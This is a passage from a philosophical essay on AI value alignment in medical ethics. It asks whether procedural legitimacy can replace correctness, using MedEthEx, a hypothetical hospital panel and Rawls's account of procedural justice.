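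MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, shows why some people want to change the aim. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, one ethicist trains it by rating how strongly four duties bear on each possible response to a case and saying which response is right. The program finds a rule that fits all her judgements and applies it to new cases. It can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so at best it predicts what that ethicist would say. A patient could reasonably ask why her opinion should determine his treatment.

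Under the proposal to replace correctness with legitimacy, the hospital would ask whether the people affected had a say, whether the reasons are public, and whether somebody answers for the decision, rather than whether the model's answer is right. Blunt recommended something similar for systems meant to decide better than people do. The proposal helps when reflective equilibrium leaves several defensible rules, because the hospital can then choose one without claiming that the losing side reasoned badly. It also gives the patient somebody to complain to and a way to appeal, which a high test score does not.

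But a fair procedure can endorse bad reasoning. Suppose a panel of 12 patients, doctors and members of the public holds open hearings on whether doctors may warn patients' relatives. The model's estimate of the chance that one patient's sister will develop a disease is 50%, but the true figure is 25%. The panel votes 8 to 4 to allow warnings, and several members vote in favor because of the false estimate, so the argument for the rule is wrong even though the procedure was fair.

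Defenders can reply that open hearings make such mistakes easier to find. Douglass, for example, found Weber's programming error once he had the tape. This is a good reason to hold hearings, but it depends on hearings leading to better reasoning, so it doesn't support giving up correctness as an aim.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* distinguishes procedures that make a result fair from procedures that try to reach a result that is already correct. A lottery is the first kind, because whoever wins a fair draw ought to have won. A criminal trial is the second kind, since even a fair trial can convict an innocent man. Voting on the size of the sister's risk is like a trial, because the vote can't change the risk. Voting on how much weight to give her interest in knowing may be more like a lottery, at least for an anti-realist. A realist will disagree, and even a constructivist need not accept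 the panel's vote, since the procedure that makes a rule correct would involve better-informed people than those on the panel.

Legitimacy therefore seems a good way to choose among answers whose reasoning has already passed the available checks, but a poor substitute for those checks. The hospital could first have specialists look for factual mistakes and contradictions, including errors that anyone can confirm once they are pointed out. The panel would then decide how to weigh privacy against warning, and publish the reasons of both the eight members who voted for the rule and the four who voted against it.
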